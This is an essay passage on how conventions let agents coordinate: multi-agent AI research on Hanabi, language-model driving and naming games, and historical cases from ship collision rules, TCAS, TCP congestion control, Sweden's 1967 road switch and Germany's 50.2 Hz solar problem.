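Hu and colleagues proposed *Other-Play*, a change to self-play that makes arbitrary habits useless during training. Before each practice game, the program shuffles the colour names separately for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red. The rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so this doesn't change the game. But a convention such as "blue means play your first card" stops working, because the partner may see a different colour. Training therefore favours the strategy with the highest average score when paired with all relabelled versions of itself, whereas ordinary self-play favours the one that scores highest when paired with an identical copy.

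In the lever game, suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Agents trained by self-play never settle on it, because the other nine pay 1. But two strangers who each pick one of those nine will match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can still tell apart from the others when the levers are relabelled.

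The table shows average Hanabi scores. The "prediction task" is an extra exercise in which agents learn to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowers scores in self-play, though the prediction task alone helped strangers slightly more. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each kind of agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

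Other-Play needs a designer to specify which labels are interchangeable, and shuffling them doesn't remove every private habit. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are named. The method also can't help when no choice already stands out by its payoff. For the two robots in the corridor, left and right are mirror images, so Other-Play treats them as interchangeable and leaves each robot to choose at random.

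### Later methods

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further by training agents to take a hint at face value, as if the partner had chosen it at random. In three-player Hanabi, the paper reports that the basic version of this method scores 20.52 points with training partners (self-play) and 20.41 with strangers (cross-play), against 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. The basic version loses about 3.5 points to Other-Play with partners and gains about 3 with strangers, so on these figures it is the better choice only if more than about 53% of games are with strangers. A robotaxi company whose cars mostly meet one another would have little reason to choose it. More advanced versions of the method score higher with strangers.

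Researchers usually measure cross-play between runs of a single program, but rival companies would each write their own. To test whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of an Other-Play program with different network designs and settings. They trained each version eight times on the cooperative game Yokai and discarded the 11 that played badly even with their own partners. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, not a meaningful difference.

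This result is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions for one game, and all of them used Other-Play. Developers who want their agents to coordinate this way must first agree on a training method, and that agreement is itself a convention. It may be easier to reach than a separate agreement for every kind of encounter.

### Learning a convention already in use

A machine that joins an established population has an easier task, because it can watch what the others do. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) combines self-play with a small set of recorded examples of how the group behaves. The agent learns what works through self-play, and the examples steer it towards the convention the group uses.

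*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the examples enlarge a convention's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which self-play ends up at that convention. In the corridor, for example, a robot that keeps right with probability *p* and practises with a copy of itself gets an average score of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If the program adjusts *p* in whichever direction raises the score, a robot that starts above one-half ends up always keeping right, and one that starts below ends up always keeping left. With a bonus of *p* for matching recorded robots that keep right, the total rises with *p* whenever *p* is above one-quarter, so the robot learns to keep right from three-quarters of the possible starting points instead of half.

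An agent can learn a local convention from a few examples because it only has to tell apart a handful of workable ones. For example, if keep-left and keep-right rules seem equally likely at first, and nine in ten locals follow whichever rule is in force, then seeing three locals keep right makes the keep-right rule 729 times as likely as the keep-left rule.

An agent that learns by watching has few examples of rare events to learn from. A week of ordinary traffic contains thousands of cars keeping to one side, but perhaps no ambulance in a narrow street or robotaxi backing out of a dead end. So the agent can learn the everyday convention and still have to guess in an emergency.

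### Two rules for making way

Hammond and colleagues tested how language models, which learn many human conventions from text, respond to an approaching emergency vehicle. They further trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. In the experiment's version of these rules, American drivers move right for an emergency vehicle and Indian drivers move left. GPT-4 wrote the training questions and answers, and people reviewed them.

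In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described the scene in words, and each driving model then chose an action, such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". Hammond and colleagues counted a failure when conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two models without the extra training.

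With only 40 simulations of each kind, the true failure rates could plausibly be from about 60% to 90% for the specialised models and from 1% to 17% for the others, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The experimenters taught the models opposite rules, though, so the clash isn't surprising. The experiment shows that two models can each follow a sensible rule and together block an ambulance. It doesn't measure how often real cars will have opposite rules, and a car can use its location to select the local rule. Hammond and colleagues call it a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving.

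The study also did not pair two models trained on the *same* country's rules. Their failure rate would have shown how many of the observed failures came from the opposite rules and how many from the extra training, which can make a model worse at other things.

A model newer than GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, wouldn't necessarily do better. If it followed its training more closely, it would move to its assigned side more reliably and clash more often. It would do better only if it detected the other car's move in time or requested clarification.

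The untuned models blocked the ambulance only twice, although nobody had told them which side to choose. They were the same model, so they probably shared a default. A shared default can therefore substitute for a convention between machines built on the same model. But a developer can remove it by customising one of them, and it may still be the wrong default for the human drivers around them.

### Conventions among language models

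Language models can also develop new conventions among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

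All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Every group eventually agreed on one letter, which took about 15 rounds of play across the population with every model except the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

The groups favoured some letters over others, and tests of single agents didn't always predict which. In one experiment with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time at first, which is indistinguishable from chance. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. By the third encounter they chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to two mismatches in a row. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the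 time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The bias toward M grew as the agents kept meeting.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of the group needed varied widely with the model and the letter. In one case 2% was enough (one agent among 48), and in another it took 67%. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure.

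A fleet of vehicles that never adapts could act like a committed minority. If other companies' cars keep learning from their encounters with it, they might gradually adopt its driving behavior, good or bad. This is my extrapolation. The experiment didn't mix models, and the choice of letters affected only points. Keeping a convention that works matters more for cars than for agents in a naming game.

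The early rounds are a bigger obstacle for vehicles. When players in a naming game have ten letters to choose from and no shared history, most first encounters fail. Those failures are harmless in a game, but cars can't learn a convention through repeated crashes. They therefore have to do most of their learning in simulation, where they practise mainly with cars from the same company, so the problem of coordinating with unfamiliar cars returns.

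### Newer models that cannot talk

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on problems like Schelling's, in which players must give the same answer without communicating. They used multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They based their measure on the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. In Schelling's survey, where 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, that chance is about 75%.

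When asked just to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When asked to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose whatever was central in the list of options, while people drew on cultural knowledge. Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above.

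Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixture of families, which fits the result with the untuned driving models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between providers and between generations of models. If driving models differ in the same way, a company could make its new cars incompatible with its old ones just by updating the model.

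When Aharon and colleagues let one model think for longer, it didn't coordinate any better. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in its list, which could differ from another player's first option because the experimenters had shuffled the lists. Larger models did better in a related bargaining game, so capability has some effect. But the main analysis used openly available models, with less testing of the strongest commercial ones.

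### Can capable agents just talk it through?

Hammond and colleagues largely accept that advanced agents that want the same thing won't need to guess, because they can ask each other. They make exceptions for split-second decisions and for cases where communication would use too many resources.

In *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a language model, GPT-4o mini, drove each simulated car and could send the others messages in English. The table shows the share of cars that collided in three situations that call for negotiation.

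| Situation | No training, silent | No training, talking | Talking, after joint debriefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 90% | 88% | 3% |
| Joining a highway | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| Leaving a highway | 33% | 53% | 18% |

Without training, talking to each other helped the cars a lot in one situation, hardly at all in another, and seemed to make the third worse. Some messages were useless. Others made sense to a human reader, but the receiving car didn't act on them. The large improvement came from debriefings, in which the cars that had failed together discussed what went wrong and agreed on a convention for how each should speak and respond next time.

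The cars in these tests had trained together, so the results don't cover cars that haven't. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and a current one might well need less training. *CoLMDriver* (2025) reports that a different system, based on negotiation, achieved an 11% higher success rate than earlier driving methods.

Time is a harder limit. The original system needed about ten seconds for each decision, and a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate it, which cut the decision time to under half a second. The cars still sent messages only every half-second, and each message arrived one half-second step later. A proposal and a reply therefore took a full second, so a car at that speed travelled 30 metres before either car began to brake.

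Bandwidth matters less, because the messages averaged under 300 bytes, which is tiny for a modern radio. *SafeCoop* (2025) describes work in which cars cooperated through language alone, without sharing sensor data. Reading the messages may be harder than sending them. If 50 cars approach a junction and each sends 300 bytes every half-second, every car has to read nearly 15,000 bytes in that time and work out which parts concern it. *CoLMIN* (2026) argues that existing negotiation methods don't adequately handle conflicts that change as the cars move, or reaching agreement among several cars.

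The cars also have to mean the same thing by the same words. In the debriefings, Cui and colleagues' agents had trouble interpreting one another's longer messages and settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go". If one company's cars send "go" to mean "I am going" and another's interpret it as "you go", both cars enter the gap. If the sender means "you go" and the receiver interprets it as "I am going", both wait. The same problem arises in Hanabi. Longer sentences would remove the ambiguity but take more time. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists further requirements, including a shared picture of the scene, aligned timing and a reliable link between a car's messages and its actions.

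An agent must also detect when it needs to communicate with another. The programs on the two ships that turned into each other's path had each classified the encounter with confidence, so neither would have had a reason to call the other.

Greater capability can widen the gap between how well agents coordinate with familiar partners and with strangers. Hu and colleagues found that as they made their Other-Play networks more complex, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell. Two strangers who must choose the same one of ten identical levers have at best a one in ten chance, however intelligent they are, because there is no correct answer to work out. Capable agents can recognise that they are in such a situation, watch for clues and talk if there is time. The robotaxis stuck in Austin had time, so better communication could plausibly have freed them. Two cars merging at highway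 speed may have only a second or two, so they need to share a rule before they meet.

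## Conventions written after disasters

Safety rules for ships, airliners and computer networks came long after the first warnings, though there was not always a disaster in between. The common saying in aviation and shipping that safety rules are written in blood, meaning that people adopt them only after a catastrophe, therefore does not fit every case.

### Steamships with no agreed side

Long before steam, sailing ships had a convention that when two of them met with the wind on opposite sides, the one with the wind on its port (left) side gave way. In *Two Hundred Years of the Collision Regulations* (1976), Kemp says the earliest written rule of the road he could find was in a British naval signal book of 1776.

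This rule didn't suit steamers, because they can travel in any direction whatever the wind. In 1831 a House of Commons committee suggested rules for them. *The rules of the road* (Irish Waterways History, 2019) reprints an 1836 report in which commissioners on pilotage complained that nobody had adopted those suggestions and "the evil continues to increase".

The two bodies also disagreed about which side to use. The committee wanted steamers that met unexpectedly head-on to turn to port, while the commissioners wanted them to keep to the starboard side of rivers. *The Colregs and the Princess Alice* (Kemp, 2007) reports that ships already kept to port in the Mersey and to starboard in the Thames. These conflicting customs were the corridor game on a national scale. Bills to regulate steam navigation failed, partly because the advantages of steam seemed to rule out any interference (Bahr,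 1998).

In 1840 Trinity House, the corporation responsible for English lighthouses, issued national rules requiring two steamers at risk of collision to each turn to starboard. The following February, Viscount Sandon told Parliament that people had died because steamers had no distinct rule for passing one another. According to Hansard, the record of debates, trade minister Henry Labouchere declined to legislate, saying that the steam trade had generally adopted the Trinity House rules and that the customs for sailing ships and carriages worked without a law. But Parliament made the steamer rules compulsory from January 1847.

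### Twenty-two years of a bad rule

The new convention had a serious flaw, because in some crossing encounters turning both ships to starboard didn't separate them. Kemp's *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea* gives an example in which two ships would collide after 30 minutes if they kept their original courses, but after 15 if both obeyed the rule.

The rule of turning to starboard could also cause a collision between ships that would have passed safely, as a Captain Drew explained to a parliamentary committee in 1860. Suppose two ships are going to pass safely, starboard side to starboard side. One captain sees no danger and holds his course. The other turns to starboard as a precaution, crosses the first ship's bow and causes a collision. The collision then seems to prove there was danger, so a court blames the captain who held his course. Such rulings kept a harmful convention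 in place, because captains learned to turn to starboard in every encounter, whether or not it helped, so that they would at least be in the right afterwards.

Another captain had called such rules useless and dangerous in 1854, but Parliament extended this one to sailing ships in the same decade. The committee of 1860 called the rule "most unsatisfactory". France proposed an international conference, but Britain preferred to agree a draft with France first. The French added the give-way rule for crossing steamers, which is now Rule 15 of the collision regulations.

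The Anglo-French rules took effect in June 1863, and other countries could join by telling Britain they were willing. More than thirty had done so by the end of 1864, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Scotia* (1871). Smaller countries probably found it attractive to match the rules of two large fleets, since their ships would meet those fleets constantly.

A collision in April 1867 led to a court case that tested whether many separate national laws on ships' lights amounted to a rule for everybody. The American sailing ship *Berkshire* was in mid-Atlantic with one white light low on its bow and none of the coloured lights the rules required. An officer on the British steamer *Scotia* mistook the light for a distant steamer's, and the ships collided. The *Berkshire* sank. Its lawyer asked how many nations had to adopt a rule before it bound a sailor on the open sea. The court gave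 no number, but held that by 1867 common consent had made these rules the law of the sea, and it awarded the *Berkshire*'s owners nothing.

The drafters of 1863, in their hurry to get rid of the old rule, also dropped a good one that told steamers to keep to the starboard side of narrow channels. An official committee recommended restoring it in 1876. On 3 September 1878, before the rule was restored, the pleasure steamer *Princess Alice* met the coal ship *Bywell Castle* at a bend in the Thames. The coal ship turned to starboard, the *Princess Alice* turned to port, probably to stay out of the strong tide, and they collided. About 600 people died. The rule came back into force in September 1880. Kemp accepts that nobody can know whether the rule would have changed the captain's decision.

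### The Washington conference

The first international conference on preventing ship collisions met in Washington in October 1889. No single disaster led to it. *Mr. Bayard to Mr. Phelps*, the American invitation, cited poor fog signals and the growing number and speed of steamers. Delegates agreed that the ship with priority must hold its speed as well as its course.

The 1889 Washington conference rejected a clause telling the ship with right of way to act once the other ship could no longer prevent a collision alone. Only the United States voted for it. British committees then spent years reconsidering the clause, while shipowners and captains attacked other parts of the new rules, especially the fog signals. According to a minister's statement in Hansard, every country represented at Washington except Venezuela had agreed to the revised text by January 1897. It took effect that July,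 with the clause restored as a note. Part of the eight-year delay improved the rules, since Rule 17 still contains the restored duty.

American inland waters took much longer to get uniform rules. The United States had a single set in 1864, then split it by region. Until Congress unified the inland rules, effective December 1981, a ship leaving port could pass through as many as three conflicting sets (U.S. Naval Institute, 1981). During that work, somebody jokingly proposed that whenever vessels met, "each shall immediately stop and wait for the other to pass", which would have prevented collisions but left both vessels waiting.

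### From the Grand Canyon to Cerritos

US airlines began looking for a collision-avoidance device in 1955, a year before the Grand Canyon crash that is usually credited with starting the search. Two airliners collided over the canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. Investigators found that clouds had given the crews less time to see each other, that the crews were busy showing passengers the view, and that air traffic advisories were inadequate (summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation). Plane & Pilot's *Traffic Avoidance* credits the collision with launching a nationwide radar network and the Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA, which Congress created in 1958. These changes improved control from the ground, but airliners still had no onboard device for avoiding one another.

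That took three more decades. GAO's *Air Safety* (1986), a history by congressional auditors, describes 1971 hearings at which industry and aviation groups supported requiring such devices. The FAA replied that the available ones needed more testing, and it tested three between 1972 and 1976.

All three systems could detect only aircraft with matching equipment. If one aircraft in ten carried it and encounters were random, an equipped airliner would have protection in one encounter in ten, and only one in a hundred of all encounters would involve two equipped aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986) reports an FAA estimate that about 190,000 aircraft would need the best of the three, at a cost of $600 million. In 1976 the agency chose a design, which developed into TCAS, that queried the transponders already aboard more than 100,000 aircraft. The first airline to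 buy it would get some protection immediately, which made adoption much easier.

One FAA official accused the agency of using "delay tactics" to kill the earlier design. Government investigators found no support for his allegations of misconduct, and the compatibility argument was strong. But changing the design postponed the device again.

On 25 September 1978 an airliner and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, killing all 137 people aboard and seven on the ground. Committees from both houses of Congress held a hearing in the city a month later, recorded in U.S. Congress' *Aviation Safety* (1978). The FAA expanded its programme, and in 1981 it made TCAS the national standard. It promised to have the system working across the country by mid-1985 but did not require airlines to install it.

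The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told senators in October 1985 that TCAS would work well only once it was widespread, and that this would probably require regulation. The following April, the FAA still planned to let airlines decide whether to install it. Officials expected that once one airline installed it, the rest would follow for fear of lawsuits after a collision.

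On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico airliner and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Nineteen days later the head of the FAA announced that he would make TCAS compulsory. Congress put the requirement into law in 1987 and set a deadline of the end of 1992, which it later extended by a year.

The Cerritos crash seems to have changed the law more than the engineering. In April 1986, before the crash, the manager of the TCAS programme told GAO that commercial units would probably be available around 1990, and the first ones began flying that year. Airlines told the Los Angeles Times that they had already been planning to buy TCAS. Still, plans are easier to postpone than a legal deadline, and the programme had already missed a deadline.

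TCAS might not have prevented the collision that made it compulsory, because the Piper's transponder did not report altitude. Without that information, TCAS could not have told the airliner's crew whether to climb or descend. The FAA needed a separate rule to require altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports.

### How the early internet choked

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) describes this as the first of a series of *congestion collapses*. The engineer John Nagle had warned of such a collapse in a technical memo in January 1984.

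Computers split data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. Suppose packets have to wait five seconds in a queue, but each sender resends every second until it gets an acknowledgement. Each sender will send five copies before the first acknowledgement arrives, so four-fifths of the link's capacity goes to duplicates. The duplicates lengthen the queue, which causes more resending. Resending makes sense when a packet is really lost, but when every computer resends over a full link, hardly any new data gets through.

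Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels found that the networking software in Berkeley Unix, an operating system popular at universities, was part of the problem. Their remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* starts from *packet conservation*, the principle that a sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Each acknowledgement shows that a packet has arrived, so the sender can use acknowledgements to time new packets. The rest of the method gets a connection to that steady state and keeps it there.

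1. **Start with one packet.** A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it. The sender therefore begins with an allowance of one packet and adds one for each acknowledgement, so the allowance goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in successive round trips. Jacobson called this *slow start*, because older software could send a whole batch at once.
2. **Wait long enough before resending.** The sender keeps a running average of the round-trip time and of how much that time varies. In the form now standard, it waits for the average plus four times the typical variation. If round trips average 1 second and typically vary by half a second, it waits 3 seconds. It doubles the wait each time a resent packet also goes unanswered.
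3. **Slow down after a loss.** The sender treats a missing packet as a sign that the link is full. If its allowance was 16, it notes half of that, 8, as a safer level. It then restarts from 1, doubles its allowance each round trip until it reaches 8, and after that adds only one packet per round trip.

The last step also helps computers share a link fairly without exchanging messages. Suppose a link has room for 16 packets, and one sender has an allowance of 12 while another has 4. When the link overflows, both halve their allowances, to 6 and 2. If we leave out the restart, both then grow at the same rate until the link is full again, at 10 and 6. After the next overflow they reach 9 and 7. The difference between them halves with each overflow, so they approach equal shares. A lost packet is a signal both senders can observe, much like the traffic light at the gap.

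Unlike a driver at a traffic light, though, a sender could gain by disobeying. If the others slow down, a sender that doesn't will take some of their capacity, so universal restraint is not an equilibrium.

The new methods spread anyway because few users ever had to decide whether to adopt them. Jacobson and Karels put them into Berkeley Unix, and computer makers and universities got them with the software they were already using. Someone who wanted to cheat would have had to modify their own operating system. In October 1989 the internet's engineers added slow start and congestion avoidance to their published requirements for connected computers, but had no legal power to enforce those requirements. The network was also small. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* gives a figure of 10,000 users in 1986 and describes the solution as still in use.

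A convention that spreads by default can be hard to improve. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes TCP Vegas, a controversial 1994 proposal in which a sender slows down when delays grow, before any packets are lost. This keeps queues short, but a computer using it can lose capacity to computers that slow down only after losing packets, so the first users may be worse off.

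### The delays compared

In the table, "warning" means the earliest documented warning or search for a remedy described above.

| Convention | Warning | Disaster | Rule | Wide adoption | Years from warning to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing rules for British steamers | 1831 | Several collisions | 1840 | 1841 by custom, 1847 by law | 10 to 16 |
| Anglo-French steering rules | 1854 | No single one | 1863 | 1864 | 10 |
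| Keeping to starboard in channels, restored | 1876 | 1878 | 1880 | 1880 | 4 |
| Washington rules | 1888 | No single one | 1889 | 1897 | 9 |
| TCAS on US airliners | 1955 | 1956, 1978, 1986 | 1987 | 1993 | 38 |
| Slowing down on a congested network | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 | About 1990 | About 6 |

These figures depend on the starting date. Airlines in 1955 had no workable device to adopt, so measuring the TCAS delay from the 1971 hearings, which gives 22 years, may be fairer. The date for networks is approximate because nobody had to report which software they were running.

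The network engineers were among the fastest to respond, and they needed no treaty or law. They could test a fix within days and distribute it as a software update, whereas airlines had to wait for certified equipment that cost up to $100,000 per aircraft.

### What the disasters supplied

The disasters were rarely the first proof of a hazard. Officials knew about steamer collisions in 1831, and about the missing channel rule two years before the *Princess Alice* sank. The network collapse comes closest to being an exception, because it gave Jacobson and Karels a severe failure nearby that they could measure. Nagle had already warned of the danger, but they still had to work out which parts of the software to change.

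Political attention was more important in aviation. The Grand Canyon collision also brought funding for radar and a new agency. The San Diego collision led to a hearing and a larger research programme, and the Cerritos collision to a deadline. Attention to one hazard can also help with another. Between 1810 and 1850, 1,070 accidents on American rivers destroyed the vessels involved and more than 4,000 people died aboard steamboats, but only 45 vessels were lost in collisions. The steamboat disasters of the 1840s led Congress to create a board of inspectors in 1852, which then wrote the country's first system of passing signals for inland waters.

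Cerritos also helped to end an argument about which system to adopt. The main US pilots' union called the version of TCAS then in testing dangerous, and wanted the FAA to wait for one that could also tell crews to turn. The FAA chose the version that was nearly ready. The most important disagreements about rules for ships ended differently. Trinity House chose the side on which ships should pass in 1840, and Britain and France settled their differences over the 1863 rules by exchanging drafts. A disaster shows that people need a rule, but it may not show which of several workable rules to choose.

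Near misses seem to attract much less attention than collisions. The international rule that pilots must follow TCAS came only after the Überlingen collision, although the near miss in Japan had exposed the same conflict between TCAS and controllers' instructions the year before.

### Do conventions really need a disaster?

Histories of safety rules usually start from accidents, which biases the sample. Suppose operators face 100 hazards and agree on conventions for 70 of them before any disaster, but for the other 30 only after one. A list compiled from accident reports will include only those 30, so every rule on it will have followed a disaster, even though most of the hazards never led to one.

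Some of the 70 would look like the old rule for sailing ships, which seamen probably followed as a custom before anybody wrote it down. They may have learned it from collisions that have since been forgotten, so it is weak evidence against the belief. The Washington rules are better evidence, because the Americans explained at the time why they wanted a conference. Drone operators around Dallas likewise began sharing flight plans before any serious collision between delivery drones.

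Hindsight did not create the documented warnings, because the commissioners of 1836, the committee of 1876 and the accident investigator of 1985 all gave them before the disasters that later seemed to prove them right. In each case the authorities could have acted sooner, and in the first two they needed no new technology.

But warnings are a biased sample too, because historians usually find them by working backwards from an accident. Archives must also contain warnings about dangers that never materialised, and a government that had acted on all of them would have adopted many useless rules. Acting early can also mean choosing badly. Trinity House responded to a real hazard in 1840 with a rule that caused collisions for 22 years, whereas the FAA's long search led to a device that could protect an airliner from aircraft that didn't carry it. That risk doesn't excuse the delay over the 1876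 recommendation, because steamers had already used the channel rule for more than 20 years.

Researchers could run a fairer test by tracking every recommendation that accident investigators made in a given year and recording whether regulators adopted it, how long they took, and whether an accident happened first. That would show how often authorities act in time, which a collection of famous disasters cannot show.

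## Establishing a convention before a disaster

A convention that works only when both sides follow it does little for the first machines to adopt it. If a share *p* of vehicles follows the convention and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles follow it in *p*² of meetings, and only one does in 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share following the rule | Both follow it | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
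| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |

If half of vehicles follow the rule, it works in only a quarter of meetings. For it to work in 99% of meetings, 99.5% of vehicles have to follow it.

Suppose following a shared rule costs an operator 100 a year and would save it 400 a year if everyone else followed it too. If a share *p* of the other operators follow the rule, the operator saves 400*p*, so adopting pays only once a quarter of the others have adopted. Below that share, each operator does better by waiting, so "nobody adopts" and "everybody adopts" are both equilibria. A law or a subsidy can push a group past the threshold, after which adoption pays for itself.

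Random meetings are a pessimistic assumption, though. If 10% of vehicles adopt a rule and are spread evenly over ten equal cities, the rule works in 1% of meetings. If they instead make up all the vehicles in one city, it works in every meeting there, which is 10% of the total. It therefore makes sense to start a new convention in one place and get everyone there to adopt it.

### Why operators wait

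A small fleet gives little warning of the failures a larger one may have. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 vehicles and 499,500 among 1,000, about a hundred times as many. Suppose the vehicles share the same streets and each pair, in either fleet, is equally likely to have a serious failure. If the small fleet can expect 0.05 serious failures a year, the large one can expect about five. The small fleet has a 95% chance of a year with none, so its operators may reasonably conclude that they have no problem.

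Companies may also agree that they need a rule but disagree about which one. On a narrow street, one company's cars might reverse if they entered last, while another's might reverse if they are closer to a gap. Either rule would work, but the company whose rule is adopted avoids rewriting and retesting its software. Schelling's players faced a similar choice when heads and tails paid them unequal prizes. Each company loses little by holding out while its cars rarely meet the other's, and by the time they meet often, both companies have more software to change.

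An early rule may be wrong, which is a good reason to wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. He recommended choices that are easy to correct.

The dilemma matters less for some parts of a convention than for others. Operators can settle a choice between left and right, or between the higher and the lower serial number, straight away, because either option works and they would learn nothing by waiting. Experience helps more with choices where some answers are better than others, such as the distance at which a ship should turn or how hard a car should assume others will brake. Trinity House got a choice of this kind wrong in 1840. It would help to give such rules a version number and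 a review date, so that correcting one doesn't require a new campaign.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden replaced a convention that millions of people already followed. Until 1967 its drivers kept left, while drivers in all the neighbouring countries kept right. Over 90% of Swedish drivers also had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. In a 1955 referendum, 83% voted to keep driving on the left, but parliament approved the change in 1963. The number of cars had tripled to 1.5 million, and forecasters expected 2.8 million by 1975, so every year of delay would have made the change harder.

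A gradual change would have caused a head-on conflict at every meeting where only one side followed the new rule. As the table above shows, these would have made up half of all meetings midway through the change. The only safe way to change was for everyone to switch at once.

A state commission therefore planned to switch traffic to the right in a single morning. Workers put up extra traffic signals wrapped in black plastic and painted new road markings under black tape. They also removed or replaced about 350,000 signs. A four-year education programme prepared the public. On Sunday 3 September 1967, the government banned non-essential traffic from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. Anyone still driving had to stop at 4:50, move carefully to the right-hand side, stop again and wait until 5:00.

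On the day in 1967 when Sweden switched to driving on the right, police recorded 157 minor accidents, 32 of them with injuries. The following Monday had 125 accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. By 1969 accident rates had returned to their previous level, so the early improvement probably came from nervous drivers taking extra care. The figures are good evidence that a population can switch conventions safely, but they don't show that driving on the right is safer. Sweden's success was probably not a fluke, since Iceland made the same change in a single day in 1968 and Okinawa switched to the left in 1978.

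Swedish trains and the Stockholm metro kept running on the left. They never met cars head-on, so they did not need to follow the same rule.

Machines could switch even more neatly, since an operator can program a whole fleet to change rules at the same second. But some vehicles will miss the update. If 1% do, about 2% of meetings will be between vehicles with different rules. Operators could prevent this by programming vehicles not to start without the current version, which would serve the same purpose as Sweden's ten-minute stop.

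### The 50.2 Hz problem

Germany's solar panels had the opposite problem, because they all followed the same rule and the rule was dangerous. The European electricity grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when power stations supply more electricity than people use and falls when they supply less. Under requirements from 2005 and 2006, small generators had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, as Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys explains. Solar power was negligible then, so losing it would hardly have mattered.

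By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the local low-voltage network. Inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, each measured the grid's frequency and switched off at the same threshold, 50.2 Hz. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could have pushed the frequency past that threshold and cut off a large part of the country's supply at once, causing a severe shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares the power at risk to that of 9 to 13 large power stations. The reserve for the whole European grid could cover a loss of 3 gigawatts. If all the low-voltage solar capacity had used the 50.2 Hz setting, losing it would have exceeded that reserve even when the panels were running at just 14% of full power.

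An inverter that switches off does no harm if the others stay on, so the 50.2 Hz problem fits the definition of a coordination failure. It resembles the Flash Crash, when trading firms separately paused trading for sensible reasons and left the market without buyers. Testing two inverters together would not have revealed the problem. DNV, a company that tests and certifies energy equipment, concludes in *The German 50.2 Hz problem* that engineers need to test the system as well as its components.

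The remedy for new systems was to have inverters reduce their output continuously as the frequency rises, according to Clean Energy Wire. Engineers gave many older inverters different shut-off frequencies, pv Europe reports. If, for example, 20 gigawatts of inverters are divided equally among ten thresholds, each step removes 2 gigawatts, which the reserve can cover. The first few steps may remove the surplus before the frequency reaches the remaining thresholds. The thresholds work like a tie-break, since it matters little which inverter gets which one as long as they differ.

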